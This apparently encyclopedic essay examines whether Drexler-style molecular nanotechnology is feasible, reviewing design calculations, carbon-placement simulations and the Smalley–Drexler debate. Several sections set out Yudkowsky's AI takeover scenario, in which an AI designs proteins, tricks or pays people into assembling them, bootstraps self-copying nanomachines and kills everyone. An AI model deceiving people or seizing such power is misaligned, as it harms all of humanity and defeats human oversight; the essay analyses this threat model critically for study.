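# Molecular nanotechnology in AI takeover stories: whether it is feasible, and whether detailed scenarios weaken the case

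## What molecular nanotechnology is and how it entered the argument about AI

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making complex products, in which machines would guide molecules into chosen positions and bond them there, building each object to an exact atomic plan. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s. Nobody has built such a manufacturing system, and scientists disagree about whether it is possible.

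Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that advanced AI could kill everyone. Since the 2000s he has used molecular nanotechnology in a takeover story, a step-by-step account of how an AI might gain control over humanity. Critics reply that the technology may be impossible, that a story with so many specific steps is improbable, or that it sounds like science fiction. Some treat the story's weakness as a reason to dismiss the risk itself.

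### What the term covers

The prefix "nano" means a billionth, and "nanotechnology" now covers nearly any work on structures a few billionths of a metre across. Most of that work is routine science. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the subject, lists carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (DNA strands that fold into designed shapes) and the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which uses a tiny current between a sharp probe and a surface to image single atoms and can also move them. These are all nanotechnology in the broad sense, but none is a programmable way of manufacturing objects large enough to see, which is what Drexler proposed. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a chapter in a 2008 scholarly collection, makes the same distinction on the basis of risk. It argues that most nanoscale technologies pose no significant risk of global catastrophe, but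 that "molecular manufacturing", another name for Drexler's proposal, poses several.

The proposal's central process is mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking a chosen chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules. In ordinary chemistry, a chemist puts the ingredients into a liquid or gas, sets the temperature and pressure, and lets the molecules collide at random until enough of them have reacted. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the computational physicist and blogger titotal (2023) describes the hope that replacing these random collisions with controlled ones would let a machine assemble very complex structures atom by atom or molecule by molecule.

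Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. So hardly anyone doubts that molecular machines can exist, but there is doubt about whether a different kind could work with stiff solids instead of flexible chains and make a far wider range of products.

### From Feynman's talk to Drexler's assemblers

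Histories of the idea usually begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. The published transcript, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), consists mostly of calculations about how far things could be shrunk. If the pages of the Encyclopaedia Britannica were shrunk 25,000 times, they would fit on the head of a pin, and each dot of a printed picture would still be about 32 atoms across. Feynman then imagined how to manufacture tiny things. An operator would control a set of mechanical hands a quarter of the usual size, those hands would make ten sets a quarter of their own size, and so on. A billion lathes, each 4,000 times smaller than a normal one, would need less than 2 per cent of the material in one full-sized lathe.

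Feynman discussed single atoms only towards the end of his talk. He could see nothing in the principles of physics that ruled out "maneuvering things atom by atom", as long as the arrangement was chemically stable. He expected practical problems, for instance that small parts would stick together, so that a nut would not drop off its bolt. He also guessed that by the time physicists could build molecules to order, chemists would have learned to synthesise anything, which would make the physicists' method useless.

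The talk puzzled its audience. According to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (2010), one listener recalled that people in the room feared Feynman meant there were plenty of lousy jobs in physics. Eigler, in *Feynman's Vision*, dates the talk's fame to the 1990s, when nanoscience was already well under way. Toumey (2008), in *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology*, asks whether the talk influenced the science at all or whether people wrote it into the history afterwards. The talk is weak evidence of feasibility, since a very good physicist looked for a law of nature in the way and didn't find one, but he had no design for an atomic-scale machine.

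Drexler proposed a route to one. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, suggested starting with proteins, which cells already build to atomic specifications, instead of working downwards from lathes. His path runs as follows:

1. Learn to design proteins that fold into a predictable shape.
2. Use such proteins as the parts of machines that can hold reactive molecules in place and force them together.
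3. Use those machines to build a second generation out of compact, strongly bonded solids, which could work without water and at extreme temperatures.

In 1981 chemists could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that this need not block the first step. He reasoned that designing a protein to fold predictably is easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because evolution never selected proteins for being easy to predict, while a designer can choose sequences that are. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has some 10<sup>1300</sup> possible sequences, so even if only one in 10<sup>700</sup> folded predictably, about 10<sup>600</sup> usable ones would remain.

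For the second step, he pointed to parts that nature already supplies, such as collagen for cables and the rotary motor that turns a bacterium's tail. The third step has less support from nature, since cells contain no example of protein machinery building stiff, diamond-like machinery. Drexler instead cited the achievements of organic chemistry and the advantage of being able to select a bond by its position. He acknowledged that his argument relied on analogy with existing systems rather than proof, and he warned twice that it would be foolish to underestimate the time and effort involved.

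Drexler took the idea to a wider public in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which opens with coal and diamonds as an example of how much the arrangement of atoms matters. The book's central device is the assembler, a hypothetical molecular-scale machine that would build structures by mechanosynthesis, possibly including copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, reproduces a description of an assembler as a box with a stubby robot arm a hundred atoms long, a tape that directs the arm, and conveyors that bring in molecules for it to put in place. To give a sense of the speed, the description cites fast enzymes, which process almost a million molecules per second.

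An assembler's ability to copy itself matters more than its speed. A single assembler, however fast, would take an extremely long time to make anything visible, but if each one can build another, forty rounds of doubling turn one machine into about a trillion. Advocates later came to prefer the nanofactory as a goal. This is a hypothetical larger system in which many such machines work in parallel to make visible amounts of product. In the version titotal describes, a nanofactory could also build a second nanofactory.

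Molecular nanotechnology has had several names. According to *De novo protein design space extends far beyond biology*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded and has since left, he first published on the subject as "molecular engineering" and renamed it "nanotechnology" in 1986, and a more recent name is "atomically precise manufacturing". His technical treatise *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied most of the calculations behind the idea.

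"Diamondoid" causes more confusion because it has two conflicting meanings. In chemistry, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons. The simplest, adamantane, is a single cage, and larger ones are several cages joined together. Advocates of molecular nanotechnology use the word for any stiff, strongly bonded solid resembling diamond, and have extended it to carbon nanotubes, silicon carbide and even sapphire, which contains no carbon. They want such materials because most others are too weak for the machinery they envision. titotal, who has done some research on aluminium oxide (the substance of sapphire), had never heard anyone call it diamondoid, and warns that the advocates' usage might annoy materials scientists. A chemist and an advocate can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether "diamondoid" structures exist.

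### Yudkowsky's story

Drexler himself discussed molecular machines and AI together. *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, lists a chapter called "Thinking Machines" in its contents. In a passage reprinted by Frauenfelder (1998), Drexler asks what people will do when replicating assemblers can make almost anything, and then what they will do when AI systems think faster than humans.

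Yudkowsky combined nanotechnology and AI into one argument in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which also contained the chapter on nanotechnology. Neurons are slow, and he estimated that physics would permit a brain that runs a million times faster than a human one, completing a year of thinking every 31 seconds. He called it a failure of imagination to assume that such a mind could act on the world only as fast as people carried out its orders. He imagined human civilisation locked in a box, able to affect the outside world only through arms that moved at microns per second, and argued that people would put all their ingenuity into finding the quickest way to build faster arms.

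He called what such a mind would be after "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant any means of acting on the world at large scale and high speed. Molecular nanotechnology fitted for two reasons. Its basic operations would be very fast, with Drexler's designs completing more than a million per second, and its parts are atoms, which are identical and in ready supply. Yudkowsky then sketched one way to get there:

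1. The AI solves the protein folding problem well enough to design proteins for particular jobs.
2. It orders the molecules online from commercial laboratories, and pays or tricks somebody into combining them.
3. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can take instructions from outside, much as a ribosome does.
4. The crude machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

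This is close to Drexler's 1981 path, with proteins first and stronger materials later. The main difference is the timetable. Drexler had warned about the effort each stage would take, while Yudkowsky imagined the whole sequence taking on the order of a week from the moment the AI could solve protein folding. At a millionfold speedup, the AI would have more than 19,000 years of thinking time in that week. But the physical work would also have to fit into the week and succeed with very little trial and error, and much of the dispute about feasibility is over whether it could.

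The story reappeared in June 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will be lethal. The early stages are the same, shortened to a few lines. Yudkowsky also mocked critics who used to doubt that even a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could solve protein folding. He wrote that this objection had become less common since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 supports his case on the first stage but has no direct bearing on the fourth, where the machines improve one another.

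The 2022 version also adds an ending in which the finished machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements in the air, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill everyone at the same moment. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote only that an AI with such technology could rearrange matter as it liked and would not need robot armies or blackmail.

### A lower bound, not a forecast

Yudkowsky never presented any of this as a prediction. In 2008 he introduced the sequence as "one imaginable fast pathway" and said that it was only something he had thought of himself, and that he was not smart enough to know the best route. He wrote that if one path is blocked, the AI chooses another, and he allowed that there might be other ways to get fast manipulators.

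*AGI Ruin* uses the story to illustrate a more general claim, that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reasonable channel to the outside world would not find it hard to gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. Yudkowsky calls nanotechnology "the concrete example I usually use" and the story his "lower-bound model" of how a superintelligence would kill everyone if it had no wish to avoid doing so. He considers it a lower bound because a human came up with the plan, so something much smarter could do at least as well, probably by some method no human has considered.

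This defence works against the objection that events are unlikely to unfold in just this way, but it works less well against a chemist who doubts that the machines could work, because a lower bound is still a claim about the world. A weak chess player might point to a line of moves and say the grandmaster can win by at least this route. If the line loses, the weak player was wrong about it, even though the grandmaster may well win another way. Similarly, if the machines in the story cannot work, the story fails as a lower bound, and the general claim needs other support.

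How much other support it has depends partly on how the rest of the essay uses nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's examples of dangerous systems include one that could build a molecular nanosystem, but also one that could hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that could treat people as machinery to manipulate. Nanotechnology plays a larger part in his discussion of how to stop other people from building a lethal AI. His usual example is an aligned AI that uses nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He says that he isn't proposing this, and that the example slightly overstates the power needed.

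### "Diamondoid bacteria"

In *AGI Ruin*, the machines that kill people are "diamondoid bacteria", the best-remembered phrase in the story. titotal traced the phrase's first appearance online to a tweet of 15 September 2021 and found no match in Google Scholar. Nearly every other use came from Yudkowsky or from someone quoting him. The scenario is older than the phrase, since for about ten years before titotal wrote, Yudkowsky had been telling a version that ended in diamondoid nanotechnology.

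The machines would not be actual bacteria, and titotal guesses that Yudkowsky wanted a vivid image that made nanobots seem more real. But the phrase sounds like an established scientific term, so a curious reader may look it up, find nothing, and decide that the whole idea is invented.

### Feasibility, need and persuasion

The conjunction rule of probability applies to any story made of steps like these. Under this rule, "A and B" is never more probable than A alone. For example, rain and a late train tomorrow cannot be more likely than rain tomorrow. Yudkowsky's essay "Burdensome Details" warns readers against forgetting the rule. What it implies for his own story depends on what the story is for, and arguments about nanotechnology and AI tend to treat three questions as one, although each needs different evidence.

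One question is whether anyone, human or AI, could build the technology, and how quickly. Calculations, chemistry and laboratory results bear on that. Another is whether the case for AI risk needs the technology, which is a matter of logic and depends on whether the conclusion still follows without it. A person can think assemblers are impossible and still fear AI for other reasons, or think they are possible but doubt that an AI would want to use them on anyone.

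A separate question is how the scenarios affect an audience, which can't be settled by chemistry or logic. One worry is that readers will search for "diamondoid bacteria" and find nothing, and that worry would remain even if the machines turned out to be easy to build.

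## Design calculations: what physics appears to allow

Drexler first presented his calculations for molecular nanotechnology in his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), and expanded them into *Nanosystems* a year later. He described each machine in enough detail to work out how it would behave, then checked whether known physics would stop it from working. He did this for bearings, gears, pumps, robot arms, mechanical computers and entire manufacturing systems, none of which anyone could make. Only the last two of the sixteen chapters in *Nanosystems* discuss how to get from existing technology to the first such machine.

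Drexler calls this kind of work "theoretical applied science". Its results are lower bounds on what is possible. If a cautious design for an arm could place a molecule to within a tenth of a nanometre (nm), the best possible arm can do at least that well. The designer can leave out some details if the margins for error are wide enough to cover them.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the main bounds in *Nanosystems*, which are ambitious: each device would perform more than a million operations per second, a system could assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours), and a production system could double its capital stock in the same time. Rintamaki thinks the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the machines turn out slower or weaker than the book suggests, but found only a handful of relevant experiments.

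In a 2003 open letter to the chemist Richard Smalley, who had called assemblers impossible, Drexler compared his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik and to calculations of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. The comparison is fair in that people worked out what a rocket would need to reach orbit long before they could build one. But Drexler chose two cases that ended in success. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer in the 1830s and never finished it, and the working machines that came a century later used quite different parts. A calculation like Drexler's can rebut the claim that physics forbids a machine, as long as the model includes every effect that matters. It gives little idea of whether there is any way to build the machine, how long that would take, or what it would cost.

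### How much heat would shake the arm

Molecules at room temperature are always jiggling, and an arm that shakes by more than the width of an atom can't choose where to form a bond. The size of the shaking depends on the arm's stiffness, k<sub>s</sub>, which is the force needed to push its tip aside by a given distance. Pushing the tip a distance x from its resting place takes an energy of

E = ½ k<sub>s</sub> x²

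At temperature T, the probability of finding the tip at a position with energy E is proportional to e<sup>−E/kT</sup>, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

probability ∝ e<sup>−k<sub>s</sub>x²/2kT</sup>

This is a bell curve with its peak at the resting place. A bell curve with standard deviation σ has the form e<sup>−x²/2σ²</sup>, so

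σ = √(kT / k<sub>s</sub>)

For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m) at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules and σ comes to about 0.02 nm. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nm long. The tip would have to stray by more than seven standard deviations to miss by that much, which would take about 29 times the thermal energy kT, so it would hardly ever happen. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, σ falls to about 0.002 nm. (The formula ignores quantum effects, which matter more than heat for very light parts at such temperatures. *Nanosystems* treats them separately.)

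A stiffness of 10 N/m is modest compared with the stretching stiffness of a single carbon-carbon bond, which is about 440 N/m. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's design for an arm 100 nm long and 30 nm thick, with about four million atoms in 49 moving and fixed parts. He calculated that it could hold a molecular fragment steadily enough to react with the correct end of a carbon-carbon double bond, with perhaps one error in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts.

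But the formula applies to everything between the workpiece and the base, and the softest part matters most. The tool at the end of the arm bends easily because it has to be thin enough to reach the reaction site. Drexler put the sideways stiffness of one tool, which would pull hydrogen atoms off a surface, at about 6 N/m. A 10 N/m arm holding that tool has a combined stiffness of only 3.75 N/m, which raises σ to 0.033 nm. Stiffening the arm can't bring σ below 0.026 nm, because the tool alone would still wobble by that much. Reducing it further requires a stiffer tool, and Drexler proposed a version with a wider base that he estimated at 65 N/m.

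So thermal motion alone does not rule the proposal out. But good aim is only one of the requirements.

### Errors, vacuum and self-copying

A machine that builds things atom by atom has to get an enormous number of operations right. If it places one atom per operation and makes one mistake in a million, an arm of four million atoms would be flawless only about 2 per cent of the time. At Drexler's figure of one error in 10<sup>15</sup>, about one arm in 250 million would be flawed. But a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> atoms, so even that rate would leave some 50 million errors in it. Large products therefore need spare parts and ways to shut down faulty units, and *Nanosystems* has sections on both.

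The tools also need a very good vacuum, because a tool that can form strong bonds with a workpiece will bond just as readily with stray molecules from the air. According to *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, a Zyvex Labs patent on an invention by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, a tool that places carbon atoms will last an average of 1,000 seconds at the temperature of liquid nitrogen only if the pressure of nitrogen gas around it stays below 1.2 × 10<sup>−8</sup> torr, about sixty billion times lower than atmospheric pressure. Laboratories have reached such pressures for decades, so this is no obstacle to an experiment. It is a much bigger problem for the free-floating machines in Yudkowsky's story, which would have to carry their own sealed workshops, take in molecules from the air, and keep every unwanted molecule out.

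The last requirement is self-copying, because a single machine would be far too slow. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, points out that a machine placing a million atoms per second would take more than a billion years to make a gram of anything. Forty rounds of doubling would produce 1.1 trillion machines (2<sup>40</sup>), which together could place a gram's worth of atoms in about 13 hours.

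If Drexler is right about speed, the forty rounds would take less than five days at 10,000 seconds per doubling. Yudkowsky's timetable of about a week looks less absurd on these figures than it does at first, although his week also has to include every step before the first good machine.

Self-copying machines can still multiply exponentially if many of the copies fail. If half of them failed, the number of working machines would grow by half in each round instead of doubling. Forty rounds would turn one machine into about 11 million, and reaching a trillion would take 69 rounds. But a machine that can make all of its parts except one can't make any working copies unless somebody supplies the missing part. An assembler therefore needs a set of reliable reactions that can make every part.

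### Placing two carbon atoms on diamond

Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle worked hardest on finding such reactions. They were the leading figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort that began in 2000. They wanted a nanofactory made mostly of diamond-like materials, so they needed a way to add carbon to diamond at a chosen spot. In the reaction they studied most, a tool would carry a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bond the pair there, and withdraw.

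Releasing the cargo is the difficult part, because at the molecular scale the tool holds it with a chemical bond rather than friction and has to break that bond at the right moment. titotal likens this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the foundation, and ripping your hand away.

*Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Merkle and Freitas, 2003) proposes a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms weakly enough to leave them on a diamond surface. The tool's body is a small cage of carbon atoms, like the diamondoids of ordinary chemistry, but the pair attaches to two atoms of another element: silicon, germanium, tin or lead. In that order, these elements form progressively weaker bonds with carbon. When the tool is pulled away, its bonds to the pair should therefore break while the pair's bonds to the diamond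 hold.

Merkle and Freitas tested the idea with density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating the energy of a group of atoms from the behaviour of their electrons. They calculated that removing the carbon pair from the tool would take 8.79 electronvolts (eV) with silicon, 7.80 with germanium, 7.25 with tin and 6.15 with lead. For comparison, the thermal energy kT at room temperature is about 0.026 eV. They expected typical errors of no more than about 0.14 eV. An error that large could change the outcome of a reaction in a flask, where molecules meet in every orientation, but they argued that it would matter less here because the tool allows only one kind of encounter.

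This first study covered only the tool, not the diamond. A version of the tool with carbon in the two key positions held the pair slightly less tightly (8.59 eV) than the silicon version did. If a diamond surface behaved like the carbon version, the pair might stay on the silicon tool rather than move to the diamond.

David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle added the diamond to the model in a 2004 paper, and the Zyvex patent reproduces its text. They modelled the diamond as a slab of 160 carbon and 40 hydrogen atoms, simulated lowering each tool onto it and raising it again, and calculated the energy at several points in each direction.

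| | Silicon tool | Germanium tool |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released when the carbon pair bonds to the diamond | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Energy needed to pull away and leave the pair behind | 5.38 eV | 4.35 eV |
| Energy needed to pull away and take the pair back | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Simulated withdrawals that left the pair behind | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The first step is easy because contact between the tool and the diamond releases more than 3 eV. Withdrawing the tool takes 4 to 5 eV, which the arm can supply by pulling. But the pull can either leave the carbon pair on the diamond or take it back, and taking it back requires less energy, by 1.85 eV with silicon and 0.66 eV with germanium. The researchers had not expected this, and concluded that their tools would be better at removing carbon pairs from diamond than at depositing them.

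They then simulated the withdrawal in five runs per tool, each covering a trillionth of a second. The silicon tool pulled its cargo back in all five runs, and the germanium tool did so in four. They estimated a success rate of around 20 per cent for germanium, good enough for a first demonstration but not for manufacturing. But one success in five runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 70 per cent, so the runs are only weak evidence that germanium is better than silicon.

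Their explanation for the one success is also weak. They compared germanium's penalty (rounded to 1 eV) with about 17 eV of internal energy in the system. As a reviewer, titotal would have asked them where the 17 eV came from. It is close to the total thermal energy of about 220 atoms at room temperature, so it is probably the heat in the model. But that heat is spread over hundreds of separate vibrations, and very little of it is available to any one bond. The speed of the simulated pull may have affected the result more.

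The rest of the paper brought further difficulties:

- Loaded tools can ruin one another. Two of them can fuse at the tips, which releases energy but first requires about 1.9 eV. That would normally prevent it, except that the method tends to overestimate such barriers. One tool can also strip hydrogen from another, and here the barrier is only 0.48 eV, low enough for the reaction to happen at room temperature. Any factory would have to keep its tools apart from the moment it loaded them.
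- An empty tool needs a new carbon pair. It can get one from acetylene gas, but so slowly at room temperature that a one-litre container would need about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> germanium tools to yield one reloaded tool per second. At 600 kelvin, 420 tools would be enough. A different tool then has to remove two hydrogen atoms before the first can work again.
- The aim is barely good enough. A companion study by Peng, Freitas and Merkle found that a pair landing beside an earlier one has to arrive within 0.054 to 0.066 nm of its target, or it may settle into a stable defect. In simulations at room temperature the pair wobbled by 0.031 nm on a silicon tip and 0.046 nm on a germanium one.

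The design involves a trade-off between releasing the carbon easily and placing it accurately. Germanium releases the carbon more easily because the bond between them is less stiff, but by the formula for σ, a less stiff bond also means more wobble, so the carbon is placed less accurately.

Two years later, Peng, Freitas and colleagues (2006) got a different result in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, which followed the motion of the atoms step by step as the tool withdrew. They reported that the germanium tool works at temperatures up to 300 kelvin, and that the silicon tool works at 80 kelvin but not at room temperature. A tin version released its pair of atoms reliably but came out bent. They also simulated placing a second pair near the first and then a third in the gap between them, and they halved the wobble by adding a crossbar to the tool. The work took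 over 100,000 hours of processor time, according to *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, a Foresight Institute post by Christine.

titotal finds it strange that the atoms would end up in the higher-energy arrangement every time, but admits to not knowing enough about how such simulations handle mechanical force to judge. The two papers can in fact both be right. When someone peels tape off a wall, either the glue gives way or the paint comes off with it, and which one happens depends on what breaks first under that particular pull. The energy of the two final states doesn't decide it. Mann and colleagues had themselves allowed that the pair might stay on the diamond for this reason. So the 2006 result is believable, and it comes from a closer look at the withdrawal than five short runs. It is still a simulation by the people who designed the tool, and the collaboration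 never carried out the reaction on real diamond. Cowie, Clarcia and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, with Freitas and Merkle among them, have since worked on a silicon surface instead.

### From one reaction to a factory

Even if the germanium tool works exactly as Peng and colleagues calculated, building diamond would require other tools. Hydrogen atoms normally cover a diamond surface, and they have to be removed before the carbon is added and replaced afterwards. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) proposes nine tools for this larger task. Three remove hydrogen, add hydrogen and place carbon pairs, and the other six support them. The paper also works through the reactions needed to make and reload the tools, and catalogues 354 harmful side reactions.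 Freitas and Merkle expected high reliability at 80 kelvin but only moderate reliability at room temperature, which is a drawback for any machine meant to work in the open air or inside a body.

All of this concerns only the making of small pieces of diamond. According to Phoenix, a factory must then join molecules into parts, the parts into tiny machines, and the tiny machines into products. He wrote in 2003 that many authors had considered one or more of these stages but none had described a complete factory. Drexler had outlined an architecture for one in *Nanosystems*, including its cooling, energy use and stock of half-finished parts, but his outline depends on each component working as its own calculation predicts. The simulations of the carbon tool covered about 250 atoms, while Drexler's arm has four million. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic, says the arm's design is not well understood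 even on paper.

The first tool also has to be made without any existing tools. In the method Freitas's patent proposes, a chemist would synthesise the tip molecules in bulk, fix them upside down on a surface, and grow a diamond crystal around each one from hot gas to serve as a handle. A tiny gripper would then break the handle off. The gripper needs to be accurate to about 0.2 nm to do this, and to between 0.02 and 0.05 nm to place atoms afterwards. Zyvex Labs' patent names commercial manipulators that might be precise enough. But laboratory tests would have to establish whether the tips attach the right way up, survive the hot gas and come away clean, because the energy of the finished tool is irrelevant to these questions.

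The history of the carbon tool gives some idea of how far to trust the larger calculations. A 2003 study modelled the tool alone, and it looked suitable. A 2004 study added a diamond surface to the model, and the tool looked more likely to take carbon away. A 2006 study treated the tool's withdrawal more carefully, and the germanium version looked suitable again. These were competent studies of a single reaction, and the answer changed each time researchers included something previously left out. Any calculation for a whole factory leaves out far more than the 2003 study did.

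## Objections from chemistry, biology and expert review

Critics of molecular nanotechnology mostly objected to what Drexler's calculations left out, rather than to the calculations themselves. The best known was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He had pressed for a national programme of nanoscale research in the United States, and he told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him interested in the subject. But he thought assemblers were impossible, and the two men argued about it in public from 2001 to 2003.

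### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley used the terms "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" in a 1997 Los Angeles Times interview, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. In September 2001, he explained both problems to general readers in a Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Finney (2001), who posted excerpts to an online mailing list, thought the article would offer nothing new to people who knew Smalley's criticisms, but it is the version later writers quote.

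The electrons that join two atoms respond to every other atom close by, so an arm that pushes a new atom into place also disturbs its neighbours. Smalley concluded that a machine would have to control all of these atoms at once. He estimated that there would be five to fifteen in a space about a nanometre across, and imagined a separate manipulator for each. The fat fingers problem is that manipulators, which are also made of atoms, are too big for that many to fit. The sticky fingers problem is that a manipulator's own atoms will bond to the atom it carries, so it often can't release it in the right spot. Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable.

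Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003, which Chemical & Engineering News then printed with three further letters and an introduction by Baum (*Nanotechnology*, 2003). Drexler wrote that he had never proposed to grip single atoms. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, in which bonds hold each atom in place during the reaction. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can fix one to a surface and bring up the other on a single tool, as experimenters had already done with a scanning tunnelling microscope.

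Smalley took this as a concession. He wrote that if Drexler agreed that fingers could not place single atoms, then they could not place larger building blocks either, since those have more atoms to control. But a larger block also has more bonds holding it together, and chemists carry out reactions in flasks every day without holding any atoms. So the fat fingers argument fails against the machines Drexler described. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who has made detailed criticisms of his own, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley raised other important points but misunderstood key aspects of the proposal.

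The sticky fingers argument is stronger, because a tool that carries its cargo by a chemical bond does have to break that bond. Drexler's letters dismissed the two problems together, but he gave an answer to this one in an illustration he supplied for the feature. A tool pushes a carbon fragment into a strained double bond on the workpiece, twists by 90 degrees to break half of its own double bond to the fragment, and then pulls to break the other half. Whether the pull breaks that bond or a different one varies from reaction to reaction, as the mixed results for the carbon placement tool showed. Freitas and Merkle replied, in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that some unworkable reactions don't rule out a great many workable ones, and that if stickiness were a fundamental problem, no ribosome could build a protein. This is a good answer to the claim that "neither can be avoided", but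 someone still has to check each reaction.

### Enzymes, water and vacuum

Drexler's open letter said that assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither have nor need fingers. He meant that enzymes manage without fingers, so assemblers could too. Smalley took him to mean that assemblers would have something like enzymes inside them, and based his whole reply on that reading. He asked whether the machine contained a living cell to produce the enzymes, and how it would pick out the right one, detect damage to it, or correct a mistake.

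Smalley then argued that if the tools are enzymes, they need water and can't make anything that is unstable in it. Biology makes wood and bone but no steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or crystals of silicon, and he asked how a machine with those limits would ever build a radio or a laser. If the tools work without water, he argued, they depend on a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to say what it was.

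Drexler answered that there would be no enzymes and no cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together, which he called "machine-phase" chemistry, and he made three claims for it:

- Holding two molecules in the best orientation lets them collide repeatedly at the frequency of molecular vibrations, more than a trillion times a second, which speeds up the reaction much as a catalyst would.
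- Keeping all other molecules away prevents most side reactions.
- Chemical groups fixed next to the reaction site can do some of the work that a surrounding liquid normally does.

He also pointed out that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, either in solution or by depositing them from hot gas.

Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* quotes Drexler's later reply that experiments by Alexander Klibanov at MIT had shown since 1984 that many enzymes work without it. In a letter that appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler added that he had heard of scientists who endorsed Smalley's conclusions but of none who would endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. But an enzyme in an organic solvent is still a soft molecule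 in a liquid, and it doesn't make diamond. The industrial processes that make diamond and steel are dry, but they are hot and don't control where each atom goes. Drexler needed reactions that are both dry and selective, and none of these examples meets both requirements.

Smalley made a better argument in his last letter. He wrote that you can't make two molecules react as you wish by moving them along a few directions, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Describing the positions of 15 atoms takes 45 numbers, three for each atom. A robot arm holding a rigid tool controls at most six, three for the tool's position and three for its orientation. The other 39 settle on their own, and the reaction succeeds only if the atoms end up in the right arrangement. Smalley thought they usually wouldn't. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a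 very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably this way.

The exchange ended on this point, which is the real disagreement. Drexler had said that a chemist who gets the wrong product can change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or pick another target, and he referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the analysis. Neither man said how many reactions would be enough. A short list might be enough for diamond, if the calculations behind the nine-tool set that Freitas and Merkle published in 2008 hold, but it would not be enough for every material. Moriarty told IEEE Spectrum that Drexler had chosen his materials cleverly in *Nanosystems*, but that he had never seen why the scheme should extend to practically every element in the periodic table. Yudkowsky's story, though, might need only one good material.

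Smalley and Drexler were also arguing about different machines. Smalley wrote about a self-copying "nanobot" loose in the world. Drexler defended a desktop factory and said outright that it would contain no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots. That was a fair correction, but it means his defence doesn't cover the free-floating machines in *AGI Ruin*, which are much closer to what Smalley was attacking.

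Smalley closed by treating Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission that the idea could not work, and by accusing him of scaring children. The inference is poor, since people often fail to supply strategies for things that turn out to be possible. Freitas and Merkle argued in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that one workable design proves feasibility, while a proof of impossibility has to exclude every design. Smalley had not come close to doing that. Drexler also quoted back to him his own earlier remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong, and that those who call it possible are probably underestimating how long it will take.

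The other half of the remark favors Drexler's side. In the same book, Freitas and Merkle noted a 45-year gap between the first hand-operated self-copying machine, a set of blocks in 1957, and the first automatic one in 2002. Biologists had reassembled a living amoeba from parts by hand in the early 1970s, so adding another 45 years suggested a first assembler or nanofactory between 2015 and 2019, but none was built by then. Freitas and Merkle had thought the date would depend more on money than on technical difficulty.

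### Richard Jones and the case for soft machines

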